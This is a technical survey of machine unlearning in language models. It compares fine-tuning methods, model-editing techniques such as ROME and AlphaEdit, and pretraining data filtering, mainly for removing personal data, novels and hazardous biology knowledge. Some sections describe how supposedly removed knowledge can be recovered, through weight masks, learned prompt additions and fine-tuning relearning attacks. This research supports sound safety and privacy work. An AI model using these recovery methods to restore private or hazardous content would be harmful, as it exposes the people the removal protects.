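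The rules partly explain this. Teams submitted code, which the organizers ran on hidden forget and retain sets before scoring the resulting model. Prompts and filters don't produce a new model, so teams couldn't enter them, but they could have entered model editing methods. The organizers had also given entrants results for four fine-tuning baselines: gradient ascent, gradient difference, ascent with a KL penalty, and NPO. The contest is good evidence of what researchers do with small models when they have to change the weights, but not of what companies do with their products.

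The results also show that fine-tuning didn't become popular by solving the problem. These are the scores for the larger model:

| Team | Forgetting and retention | Privacy | MMLU | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILS-NTUA (first) | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 | 0.706 |
| ZJUKLAB (second) | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.471 | 0.487 |
| YNU (third) | 0.834 | 0.139 | 0.436 | 0.470 |
| SHA256 (disqualified) | 0.964 | 0.894 | 0.275 | 0.711 |

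The final score is the average of the other three. For the privacy score, the organizers ran a membership inference attack, which tries to tell from the model's loss whether a text was in its training data:

privacy score = 1 − 2 × |AUC − 0.5|

The AUC is the probability that the attack ranks a randomly chosen training text above a text that wasn't used in training, so 0.5 is no better than chance. ZJUKLAB's score of 0.048 means that the AUC was about 0.98 or 0.02. Either value would let an attacker distinguish the two kinds of text almost perfectly, because a loss that is consistently too high identifies training text as well as one that is consistently too low. Only three teams scored high on privacy with this model, and most scored close to zero.

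SHA256 had the highest final score, but the organizers disqualified it because its MMLU score fell from 0.494 to 0.275, below their limit of 0.371. Even the winning model reportedly produced garbage for some prompts.

### Cost, including the failed runs

Yao and colleagues say unlearning takes about as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning. In their test on harmful answers, it took about 2% of the time of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of making chatbots behave, and worked about as well. The difference is far larger when unlearning is compared with pretraining. The Harry Potter experiment reportedly took about 1 GPU-hour, compared with 184,000 for pretraining.

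But these figures are for one successful run, and a developer may need many attempts. *UnlearningSoup* timed single runs on TOFU's 10% split, using models with 1 to 3 billion weights. Gradient difference took about 10 minutes on the smallest model, and NPO took 37 minutes on one of the largest. NPO took 1.6 to 2 times as long as gradient difference on every model, presumably because it also has to compute the reference model's probabilities.

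Finding good settings took up to seven rounds of tuning, and moving to another model or dataset took another six. One reason is that the training loss keeps improving even after the balance between forgetting and retention starts to get worse, so a developer has to test the finished model to find out whether a run worked. Ramakrishna and colleagues similarly found that the same baseline settings removed too much from the larger model and too little from the smaller one.

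Thirteen runs of 37 minutes take about 8 hours, which would cost around $16 at $2 per chip-hour. Larger models cost more per run, but retraining Olmo 3 would cost $2.75 million, so repeated tuning hardly weakens the case for fine-tuning over retraining. The cost of repeated tuning matters more when comparing fine-tuning with other cheap methods. *UnlearningSoup* averages the weights of models from different runs and reports that this makes the search for good settings 2.4 to 3.3 times more efficient. ZJUKLAB's entry also merged two models trained with different settings, to balance one that had forgotten too much with one that had forgotten too little.

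### Existing code and low-rank adapters

Most unlearning methods differ from ordinary fine-tuning only in their loss. The toolkit OpenUnlearning, which Dorna and colleagues released in March 2025, builds on a standard training program from the company Hugging Face. To add a method, a researcher typically writes a new loss function, registers it under a name and lists its settings in a short file. The existing program can then load the model, compute gradients and save the result.

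Researchers can also reuse techniques that reduce the computing resources fine-tuning needs. The most common is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a layer with a 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights, about 16.8 million in all, LoRA might add the product of two thin tables, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096. Together these have 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as the original table, and only they need gradients.

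The winning SemEval team used LoRA with gradient difference. According to Ramakrishna and colleagues, LoRA's efficiency allows more training steps and a larger retain set, which was useful because the contest had a time limit. Another team, Atyaephyra, used LoRA to save memory with NPO, which normally needs a second copy of the model as its reference. Switching off the LoRA adapter turns the model back into the reference model, so one copy is enough.

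These savings have limits. Qiu and colleagues report that standard LoRA often performs poorly at selective unlearning, because the small addition can't change the model flexibly enough. Reusing code was also difficult in the contest. Several teams had no access to a multi-GPU machine and hadn't tested their code with the library the organizers used to spread training across GPUs. The organizers had to modify almost every submission by hand.

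### A finished model and a late request

If Anna Berg asks a developer to remove her address a year after a model's release, it is too late to divide the training data into shards or start logging the order of the examples, but fine-tuning requires neither. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, NPO and RMU need only the original model and some example texts. The retain set can be a sample of text similar to the rest of the training data, which outsiders rarely have.

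This probably matters even more to academics than to developers. A university group can't retrain Llama without Meta's data and computers, but it can download the weights and fine-tune them on one or a few GPUs. *GRACE* (2026), for example, ran its experiments on models of 3 and 8 billion weights with a single 48-gigabyte GPU, training for 200 steps per method. Fine-tuning may therefore dominate the literature partly because it is what researchers have the resources to study.

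Changes made by fine-tuning also stay in the weights when a developer releases them, whereas anyone who downloads the model can run it without the developer's prompt or output filter. Dorna and colleagues add that prompting methods don't scale well as removal requests accumulate.

A separate LoRA adapter is an exception because, as Qiu and colleagues point out, switching it off can bring the content back. A developer can avoid this by adding the adapter's weights to the main weights before release. But the developer can't change copies of an earlier version that people have already downloaded.

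### What model editing shares

*Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats unlearning as a special case of editing, in which the new answer is a refusal. The edit replaces "12 Mill Road" with a statement that the model doesn't know the address, rather than with a different address. The paper describes editing as lighter and more efficient than plain fine-tuning. Editing also works on a finished model after a request arrives, and needs no training logs. Methods such as ROME and MEMIT change the original weights, so the edit is included when the model is released. WISE, a newer method, stores edits in an additional memory, which a developer would have to release too.

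The one advantage of fine-tuning that editing mostly lacks is compatibility with ordinary training code. ROME and MEMIT need specialized code to locate the relevant weights and calculate a change to them. They also work poorly over a long series of edits, and they are designed for questions with definite answers, not for long texts such as novels. These limitations are reasons to prefer fine-tuning for some requests, but they are weaker reasons not to test editing on a single address, which is the kind of fact it was designed to change.

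### How benchmarks and toolkits reinforced the choice

TOFU included four baseline methods, all of which fine-tune the model. It also divided its data in a way that suits fine-tuning, with one set of examples for the forget loss and another for the retain term. Researchers adopted the methods along with the data. Even Li and colleagues, who argue for editing, took their unlearning baselines from TOFU. They note that some of these, such as gradient ascent, came from work on image classifiers.

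They also observe that most technical papers on unlearning don't include editing methods as baselines. They cite three examples rather than a systematic count, but OpenUnlearning's contents fit the same pattern. The published version has nine unlearning algorithms:

- gradient ascent and gradient difference
- two methods that train refusals
- NPO, SimNPO and AltPO
- RMU
- UNDIAL, which trains the model towards its own predictions with the scores of unwanted tokens lowered

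All nine methods fine-tune the model. Dorna and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on TOFU, credit the first four to it. The toolkit also includes 16 evaluation measures, three benchmarks (TOFU, MUSE and WMDP) and more than 450 trained models, and the TOFU and MUSE websites now direct users to it. Researchers could add an editing method, because the toolkit's template lets them replace the whole training procedure, but adding another loss is much easier.

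Later comparisons often stay within this group. *GRACE* tests gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO and RMU, which it calls a diverse set of algorithms. *UnlearningSoup* takes its seven baselines, all training-based, from OpenUnlearning. Staying within the group makes sense for an individual paper, because reviewers can compare the results with earlier ones. But if every paper does this, nobody finds out whether a method outside the group would have done better.

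Benchmarks can also favour certain methods through what they measure. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that most evaluations count a model as having forgotten if it fails to produce the original answer. Gradient ascent and NPO train the model to make that answer improbable, so they optimize almost exactly what these evaluations measure. This creates a feedback loop in which more reliable suppression looks like better unlearning. TOFU's forget quality metric avoids this by comparing the model with a retrained one, but Yoon and colleagues found that several later papers used TOFU without that comparison.

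Dorna and colleagues tested such measures by training 30 models on the information in a forget set and 30 without it, then checking how well each measure separated the two groups. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. TOFU's truth ratio scored 0.95, while ROUGE, which measures how much a model's wording overlaps with the original answer, scored 0.79. The overlap can be low because the model phrases the fact differently, or high because it repeats the harmless parts of the sentence.

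Their ranking of eight methods on TOFU shows how much the choice of measure matters. Each method got 27 tuning runs. The overall score is the harmonic mean of forgetting, privacy and utility. Privacy is how closely the model matches the retrained one under four membership inference attacks. The last column gives the harmonic mean without privacy.

| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall | Without privacy |
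|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Refusals (ordinary training) | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| Refusals (DPO) | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
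| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

The retrained model is supposed to be the ideal, and it ranks first when privacy is included, with gradient difference last. When privacy is left out, six of the eight methods beat the retrained model, and gradient difference ranks first. A benchmark that scores only forgetting and utility would therefore encourage researchers to suppress the answer far more than retraining would.

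The full ranking also depends on how Dorna and colleagues chose each method's settings. They used only forgetting and utility, because measuring privacy requires a retrained model, which a developer normally doesn't have. This may have hurt methods that can suppress an answer very strongly.

### Habit or merit?

Benchmarks only partly explain the preference for fine-tuning, because the preference came first. Jang and colleagues used gradient ascent on language models in 2022. In 2023, Yao and colleagues fine-tuned models to forget, as did Eldan and Russinovich. TOFU (2024) and OpenUnlearning (2025) later reinforced the preference. The practical advantages of fine-tuning are enough to explain why researchers chose it over retraining and over methods that require preparation before training.

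They don't explain nearly as well why researchers neglected editing. ROME dates from 2022 and MEMIT from 2023, so both were available when most of this research began. Researchers may have judged that editing would fail on long texts. That would fit its absence from SemEval, where one of the three tasks was to remove whole stories. But another task was to remove short personal details, which suit editing much better, and no team seems to have used it there either. Habit and convenient code are a more likely explanation for that task.

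## Can model editing do the same job?

Model editing can remove a few separate facts as well as the simpler fine-tuning methods, or better. It works less well for thousands of requests and is poorly suited to removing a whole novel. Like fine-tuning, it seems to leave much of the old knowledge in the weights.

### A layer as a lookup table

Alongside its attention heads, each layer of a language model has a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. This part ends by multiplying a list of numbers by a table of weights, W. Editing methods treat W as a lookup table. The list that goes in is the key, which represents the subject of the sentence. The list that comes out is the value, which carries what the model has learned about that subject:

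value = W × key

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a method called causal tracing to look for evidence of this. They ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then again with noise added to the subject's name. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer ("Seattle" in this example) by 18.6 percentage points on average. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one internal activation from the first run. Restoring the layer 15 activation at the last token of the name recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the feed-forward output at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model retrieve facts when the model processes the last token of the name.

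### ROME step by step

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which the same paper introduced, edits one fact by changing W in one middle layer. To edit Anna Berg's address, an engineer would first find her key. The engineer would run the model on her name after each of 50 short random openings, then average the lists that enter W at the name's last token.

The second step is to find a new value, which is an output of W that makes the model complete "Anna Berg lives at" with the new answer. The engineer searches for it with gradient descent while the weights stay frozen. Because the key represents the person rather than the question, the same value also carries other information about her, such as her profession. To preserve that information, the search includes a penalty for changing the model's predictions after "Anna Berg is a".

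The last step is a formula that makes the key return the new value:

W_new = W + (v − Wk) × uᵀ / (uᵀk), where u = C⁻¹k

Here k is the key, v is the new value, and v − Wk is the new value minus the old one. C summarizes the keys that ordinary Wikipedia text produces, and u is the direction along which the edit disturbs those keys least. "Rank-one" means the change is one column of numbers multiplied by one row.

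Suppose keys and values have two numbers each, and W has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 2), so it doubles every key. Anna Berg's key is (1, 0), for which W returns (2, 0). The value (0, 1) would make the model output "I don't know", so the gap is (−2, 1). If C weights all directions equally, u equals k. Multiplying the gap by the row (1, 0) gives a change with the rows (−2, 0) and (1, 0). Adding this change to W gives a new W with the rows (0, 0) and (1, 2).

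Anna Berg's key now returns (0, 1), as intended. A key at right angles to hers, (0, 1), still returns (0, 2). But Clara Holm's key, (0.6, 0.8), overlaps with Anna Berg's. It used to return (1.2, 1.6) and now returns (0, 2.2), so the edit has damaged what the model retrieves about Clara Holm.

C can prevent this. If ordinary text produces many keys like Clara Holm's, u points almost at right angles to them, close to (0.8, −0.6). The new W then has the rows (0, 1.5) and (1, 1.25). Anna Berg's key still returns (0, 1), and Clara Holm's returns (1.2, 1.6) again. But the edit now damages the output for the key (0, 1), which the sample didn't include, changing it from (0, 2) to (1.5, 1.25).

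The lookup also works in only one direction. In the question "Who lives at 12 Mill Road?", the address is the key, so an edit to Anna Berg's key may not change the answer.

### From one edit to thousands

The small side effects of model edits add up. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that as researchers made more edits with ROME or its successor MEMIT, other facts in the model changed too.

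MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, calculates one change for many facts together:

change = R Kᵀ (C + K Kᵀ)⁻¹

K contains the keys of all the facts, and R contains the differences between their new and old values. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, six in GPT-J, so that each needs only a small adjustment. After 10,000 edits, GPT-J gave the new answer 97% of the time, and its accuracy on unrelated facts was 26.6%, down from 27.0% before the edits. With ROME, which made the same edits one by one, the figures were 21% and 0.9%.

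Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to rule out damage to other facts. They collected the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, found the directions those keys hardly use, and allowed changes only along those directions. In the two-number example, (0.8, −0.6) is such a direction if we want to protect Clara Holm's key. AlphaEdit forbids changes that affect the sampled keys, whereas ROME and MEMIT only discourage such changes. This protection is approximate, because real keys use every direction at least slightly, and it doesn't cover facts unlike those in the sample.

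After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit had made the new answer more probable than the old one in 99% of cases, compared with 66% for MEMIT. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, got the same result, but the figure fell to 49% after 5,000 edits. AlphaEdit also failed on Phi-3 and Gemma 2, possibly because their layers have a different structure. Even after 2,000 edits, the models often wrote incoherent text. Suresh and Hariharan couldn't tell whether the editing or a fault in the published code caused this.

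*WISE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) copies the table W from one layer into a side memory and trains only the copy, leaving the original unchanged. Because it trains the copy by gradient descent, WISE is closer to fine-tuning than ROME is. For each question, a router measures how much the outputs of the two tables differ. The model uses the side memory if the difference exceeds a threshold and the original table otherwise. After 1,000 successive edits to Llama 2 7B, WISE scored 0.77 out of 1 for giving the new answers and 1.00 for leaving unrelated answers unchanged. ROME and MEMIT scored 0.04 or less on both measures.

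As a way to remove content, the side memory has the same drawback as a separate LoRA adapter. Anyone who downloads the model can switch the side memory off, and the original table still holds Anna Berg's address.

### Replacing a fact with a refusal

An edit becomes a removal when the new answer is a refusal, as in the two-number example. In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li and colleagues tested this on 40 facts about real authors and the world, which Llama 2 7B had learned in pretraining, and 20 facts about invented sales and employment contracts, which they had taught it by fine-tuning. The scores below show how much of the correct answer's wording appeared in the model's reply. Before removal, they were 0.82 for the real facts and 1.00 for the contracts.

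| Method | Real facts, forgotten | Real facts, retained | Contracts, forgotten | Contracts, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| DPO | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

On the real facts, AlphaEdit removed more of the targeted facts than gradient difference did and kept more of the others. Its removal also held up better when the researchers reworded the questions, scoring 0.14 on the forgotten facts compared with 0.42 for gradient difference (lower is better). However, AlphaEdit sometimes produced stray words instead of a refusal.

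The ranking reversed on the contracts. AlphaEdit destroyed most of what the model should have kept, while the method labelled DPO preserved it well. The formula given for that method is ordinary refusal training with a retain term, not DPO. With 40 contract facts to forget, the method labelled DPO also collapsed, and gradient difference did best.

Li and colleagues suggest that models may store pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge differently. A simpler possible explanation is that AlphaEdit protects facts that resemble its Wikipedia sample, and invented contracts aren't in Wikipedia. To save computation, Li and colleagues also cut the sample to 1,000 items, a hundredth of what Fang and colleagues used. Gradient difference and the refusal method, by contrast, trained the model directly on examples of the contracts to be kept.

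ROME broke the model in both tests, probably because it made too many separate edits. Many questions can share the same refusal, so the researchers could merge every five questions into one edit. With this change, ROME and MEMIT removed 80 real facts with about the same balance of forgetting and retention as AlphaEdit, and a slightly better balance than gradient difference.

These results are a good reason to test editing on single facts, but not to prefer it to the best fine-tuning methods. The comparison didn't include NPO, SimNPO or RMU. On the newer Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaEdit still had the best balance of the four methods tested, but it scored 0.52 on the facts it was meant to remove, which means that much of the information was still there.

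*Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hossain and Kagal, 2025) used TOFU's 10% split, which required 400 edits. When the new answer was the single word "dummy," ROME reached a forget quality of 0.12, above the 0.05 threshold that all four fine-tuning baselines missed. But model utility fell to 0.15, compared with 0.61 for the retrained model. When the new answers were whole sentences, ROME damaged the model so badly that it gave no output for many questions. WISE kept utility at about 0.61 but forgot almost nothing by TOFU's measure, partly because its edits didn't take effect when the model generated text. This comparison also left out NPO.

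### Forcing out the old value

An ordinary edit specifies the new value but doesn't explicitly penalize similarity to the old one. *ZeroUnlearn* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) redirects the key towards a neutral value, such as the one for the end-of-text marker, and also makes the result perpendicular to the old value. Anna Berg's old value was (2, 0), so the first number in her new value must be 0, as in (0, 1).

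The method multiplies W by a matrix that removes the old direction from every output, including those for other people. Clara Holm's output, (1.2, 1.6), would also lose its first number. In a real layer with thousands of directions, removing 50 does little damage, but removing 1,000 does much more. For large batches, Lin and colleagues therefore use a variant that finds an additive change by gradient descent and, like AlphaEdit, protects a sample of other keys.

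In tests on 1,000 facts at a time with Llama 3.2 3B, this variant reduced the score for the old answers on one dataset from 22.1% to zero, compared with 1.4% for AlphaEdit and 21.9% for ROME. The score was still 5.1% on reworded questions, and accuracy on neighbouring facts dropped from 20.6% to 12.4%. On ZsRE, a set of factual questions, the score for the old answers fell only from 33.8% to 25.3%, so most of the knowledge remained. The only standard unlearning method in the comparison was gradient ascent, which made the model unusable.

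Editing's speed advantage also seems to apply mainly to small requests. The one-step version of ZeroUnlearn took about 2.4 minutes for 10 facts but more than three hours for 1,000. In the *UnlearningSoup* tests, fine-tuning with NPO took 37 minutes to process 400 TOFU questions on a model of at most 3 billion weights, though the hardware may have differed.

### What an edit leaves behind

Hochman and colleagues found that a model has several routes to a fact, so it is puzzling that changing a single layer can change the answer. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *One Mask to Rule Them All*. They studied ROME and MEMIT edits that changed a model's answer to a factual question, for example making it say that Marie Curie discovered krypton instead of radium. They trained a single mask that sets some of the edited layer's weights to zero, then applied it to edits it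 had not been trained on.

Across three models, the mask removed 4.5% to 15.3% of the layer's weights and made the old answer more probable than the new one in 68% to 82% of cases. The same mask worked for many unrelated facts, so it can't have supplied the old answers, and the model must still have contained them.

According to Holmov and colleagues, the edited layer produces such a strong signal that later layers attend to it and give little weight to other sources. In GPT-2 XL, answers inserted by ROME had an average probability of 0.87, compared with only 0.045 for the original answers in the unedited model. The old fact seems to remain in the model, suppressed by the stronger signal from the edit.

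Other tests have also recovered facts after editing. Hossain and Kagal describe a 2023 study in which facts deleted with ROME and MEMIT were still in the model's hidden states and could be recovered with reworded questions. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) reports that learned additions to the prompt recovered about 80% of edited facts across three models and five editing methods.

In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a simple classifier could still read a secret from the model's activations after an edit, and one training step on the secret brought it back. But 50 steps on related text that didn't contain the secret did not restore it. Someone who already knows Anna Berg's address could show that the model still contains it, but a stranger would find it harder to recover the address by training the model further.

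Many of these edits inserted false facts rather than refusals, but ROME would make the same kind of change to insert a refusal. ZeroUnlearn might do better, since it removes the old value from the edited layers. But Lin and colleagues checked this removal with a two-dimensional plot of one layer's outputs, which can't rule out that the model could still retrieve the fact in another way.

### Whole people and whole books

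Removing a person from a model means removing more than one fact. Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models*, point out that editing each fact about the actor Jackie Chan separately can pull the weights in conflicting directions and leave some facts in place. Their method collects facts about a person from the public database Wikidata, rewords them, and calculates one joint change to the weights, with a penalty that keeps the individual edits similar. They report better forgetting than earlier editing and unlearning methods, with only tens of prompts per person. The method suits celebrities, but a private person like Anna Berg probably has no Wikidata entry, so someone would have to write the list of facts by hand.

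Novels are even harder to remove by editing. *KUDA* (2026) notes that editing works on facts with a subject, a relation and an object, while unlearning may have to target paragraphs without that structure. ROME averages a subject's key over random openings so that the edit works in any context. But reciting a novel depends on the exact context, because "Harry" is followed by different words at different points in the book, and one averaged key can return only one value.

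An engineer could instead try to interrupt the recitation at regular intervals. With one edit for every 50 tokens, or about 37 words, a 100,000-word novel would need around 2,700 edits. That is close to the range in which AlphaEdit began to fail, and each edit would also need a suitable subject to attach to.

Task-vector subtraction is a related way to calculate a weight change, and it works with any text. It uses the same subtraction as Huang and colleagues' extrapolation method. The engineer trains a copy of the model on the novel, records how far each weight moved (the task vector), and moves the original weights the opposite way. This relies on the model responding roughly linearly, so that if a step in one direction improves recall of the novel, the opposite step weakens it. The task vector also includes anything else the copy learned from the novel, such as how to write dialogue, and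 subtraction can damage that too. The KL penalty that Huang and colleagues use limits this damage.

Kuo and colleagues could remove fine-tuned material exactly because they subtracted the same change they had earlier added. When a model learns a novel in pretraining, there is no record of the change the novel made, so the task vector is only an estimate of what to remove. Making that estimate also requires fine-tuning the model on the novel, so choosing this method over gradient ascent does not avoid fine-tuning.

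## Is it better to filter the content out before training?

If a developer knows what to leave out before training starts, filtering is usually better than fine-tuning the content away afterwards. In tests that removed whole fields of knowledge, filtered models generally took more training to relearn the missing material than models that had gone through unlearning. Filtering is less reliable for a single address or novel, because other documents often repeat the same content. It also can't remove content from a model that has already been trained.

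### What a filtering pipeline does

Data filtering removes content from a model's training data before training begins. Developers usually apply fast rules to every document and use slower methods only on the documents those rules flag.

Some filtering rules depend on whether a website's owner permits copying. Owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated programs which pages they may copy. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe building an open Swiss model with up to 70 billion weights. The team collected these files in January 2025 from the websites that supplied the most text, then removed every page that the files closed to AI crawlers, even if the page had been copied years earlier, when it was still open. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the tokens in other languages.

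Developers find some kinds of personal data by searching for text patterns, such as a word followed by an @ sign and a domain name. The Apertus team replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with neutral markers. They left code and mathematics alone because the patterns often matched harmless strings there. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, used similar patterns for email addresses, IP addresses and phone numbers. Neither team's patterns cover street addresses, so "Anna Berg lives at 12 Mill Road" would pass through both pipelines.

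Removing a topic takes a different kind of rule. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to remove biology that could help someone make a weapon. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 relevant documents and used these as a blocklist. About 92% of the training documents contained fewer than two of the terms and stayed in. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, could then check the rest. The classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

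The last common step is deduplication, which removes repeated documents. Kandpal and colleagues treated two documents as duplicates if they shared more than 90% of their 20-grams, or runs of 20 consecutive words. A 1,000-word page has 981 such runs. Changing one word in the middle alters 20 of them, so the two versions still share 98%. But changing five words spread over the page alters 100 runs and lowers the share to 89.8%, which is below the cutoff, so both versions stay in.

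Deduplication helps because models memorize repeated text much better. Wei and colleagues inserted invented biographies into the training data up to 256 times each. When a biography appeared 16 times, an attacker who already knew most of it could use an 8-billion-weight model to infer the missing details with almost perfect accuracy. The same number of copies had less effect in a larger training set. A smaller model that saw the biographies only in the first quarter of training no longer remembered them at the end. But deduplication based on shared 20-grams would not remove paraphrases, and a model can learn the same details from those.

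### Dropping a document or only some of its words

Suppose a long newspaper article about a choir mentions Anna Berg's address, "12 Mill Road", once. With document filtering, the developer drops the whole article. With loss masking, the developer keeps the article but excludes the address tokens from the loss. The model still processes the address as context for the next words, but it isn't trained to predict the address. With token removal, the developer also replaces those tokens with a marker that means "hidden", so the model never processes the address.

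Loss masking keeps the article coherent, but the model could still learn something from the address as context. Token removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

Rathi and Radford (2026) compared the three methods in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights on educational web pages. These models were too small to show dangerous skills, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge instead, while keeping related subjects such as biology.

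To label individual tokens, Rathi and Radford used the internal features of an existing model, Gemma 2 9B, to mark medical words in a sample of text. They then trained a much smaller classifier on this sample and ran it on all the training data. The classifier used the words on both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security. It reached an F1 score of 0.894 on web pages. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged tokens that are medical and the share of medical tokens that the classifier flags.

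Filtering out individual tokens did less damage than filtering out whole documents. Among models with 521 million weights and the same loss on medical papers, those trained with only the medical tokens removed had a lower loss on biology papers than those trained with whole documents removed.

To measure how much a filtered model had missed, Rathi and Radford compared the computation it used with the computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical papers equally well. At 1.8 billion weights, the filtered model used about 30 times as much computation with document filtering and more than 7,000 times as much with token removal.

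The 7,000-fold figure for the slowdown is uncertain because it seems to require extending the trend to models smaller than any in the main series. The researchers increased the amount of text in proportion to model size, so computation grew with the square of the size, and the largest model took about 870 times as much computation as the smallest.

Other tests support the result, though. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions and about as well as before on subjects outside biology and medicine. When asked about health, the models with token filtering gave answers such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

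Token removal also made it easier to add refusals later. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer all others. The model with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no noticeable increase in other refusals. The model with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

### How quickly a model can relearn the subject

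Rathi and Radford also tested how much training it takes to restore the knowledge, which the 7,000-fold slowdown doesn't measure. They fine-tuned their filtered models on medical papers until the models predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. They compared these models with one that had gone through RMU, which pushes activations on the unwanted text towards a random direction. In models with 1.8 billion weights, relearning took 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after RMU, 3 times as many after loss masking, and 13 times as many after token removal. The advantage over RMU grew with the size of the model.

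O'Brien and colleagues ran a longer attack on models with 6.9 billion weights. For one model, they had removed every document that the blocklist flagged, about 8% of the pretraining data. That model scored at chance level on questions about the hazardous topics when it had to answer without seeing a list of options, and its other abilities didn't measurably suffer. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology over 10,000 steps, more than ten times what the best methods applied after training could withstand.

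The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a form of fine-tuning that makes the model's activations on harmful text perpendicular to the original ones. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't give the filtered models the missing knowledge. Circuit breaking worked better when they put a paper's abstract into the prompt and asked about it. The filtered models could use the information, while those with circuit breaking mostly couldn't. A filtered model with a search tool could similarly find Anna Berg's address online and repeat it.

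Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with gradient ascent. They removed the 20% of the text that a classifier rated as most medical and trained on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one ascent step on some of the removed documents. The table shows results for models with about 1 billion weights. The loss columns show how much worse each model was than an unfiltered model at predicting correct answers.

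| Method | Rise in loss, medicine | Rise in loss, biology | Tokens to relearn medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Token removal | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with ascent (DETER) | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million |

Undoing DETER took 20 times as many tokens as undoing document filtering alone, and DETER did only slightly more damage to the model's performance on biology. This is surprising, because gradient ascent on a finished model often destroys it. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that the ordinary training between ascent steps maintains the model's other abilities. Keeping separate running averages of the gradients for the two kinds of step also mattered. When the smallest model used the same averages for both, its loss on biology papers rose by 25.6 instead of 0.57.

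The absolute numbers are small, as Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge. Two million tokens are about as much text as 15 novels, and 0.10 million is less than one novel. Both figures are far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when the model predicted medical papers as well as a small unfiltered model did, and it may have reached that level largely by picking up the vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues tested specific facts. They also used larger models and about 25 times as much training text.

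Resistance to relearning is probably less important for a novel or an address than for weapons knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues argue that attackers could have trouble getting good training data, since the hazardous-knowledge datasets and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make. But a novel costs a few dollars, and someone who can train Anna Berg's address back into a model already knows it.

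### Does filtering work for books and personal data?

All three of these studies removed fields of knowledge. A classifier that misses a few medical documents still removes most of what a model could learn about medicine, but a model might learn an address from a single missed page. Wei and colleagues found that their models did better on some test questions after training on them only once.

The most direct evidence on exact wording comes from *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025). They trained models with up to 2.8 billion weights and collected 50-token passages that each model could finish when given the first half. The model with 1.6 billion weights could finish about 150,000 of them. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The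 new model could still finish up to 40% of the deleted passages.

The main reason was near-duplicates. Liu and colleagues searched the training data for a random sample of the surviving passages and found slightly different copies of each one. They also tried a much stricter filter, which deleted any text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a target passage. Only about 1% survived, mostly predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals, but this filter also removed 31% of the training data.

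These percentages may not apply to novels. The passages came from the openings of web pages, and many were boilerplate, such as standard citations for a study guide. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports a similar result after removing 1,000 memorized passages, many of them also boilerplate, from the training data of a 1-billion-weight model. A paragraph from the middle of an obscure novel probably has fewer near-duplicates than boilerplate does, though a famous opening line may have thousands.

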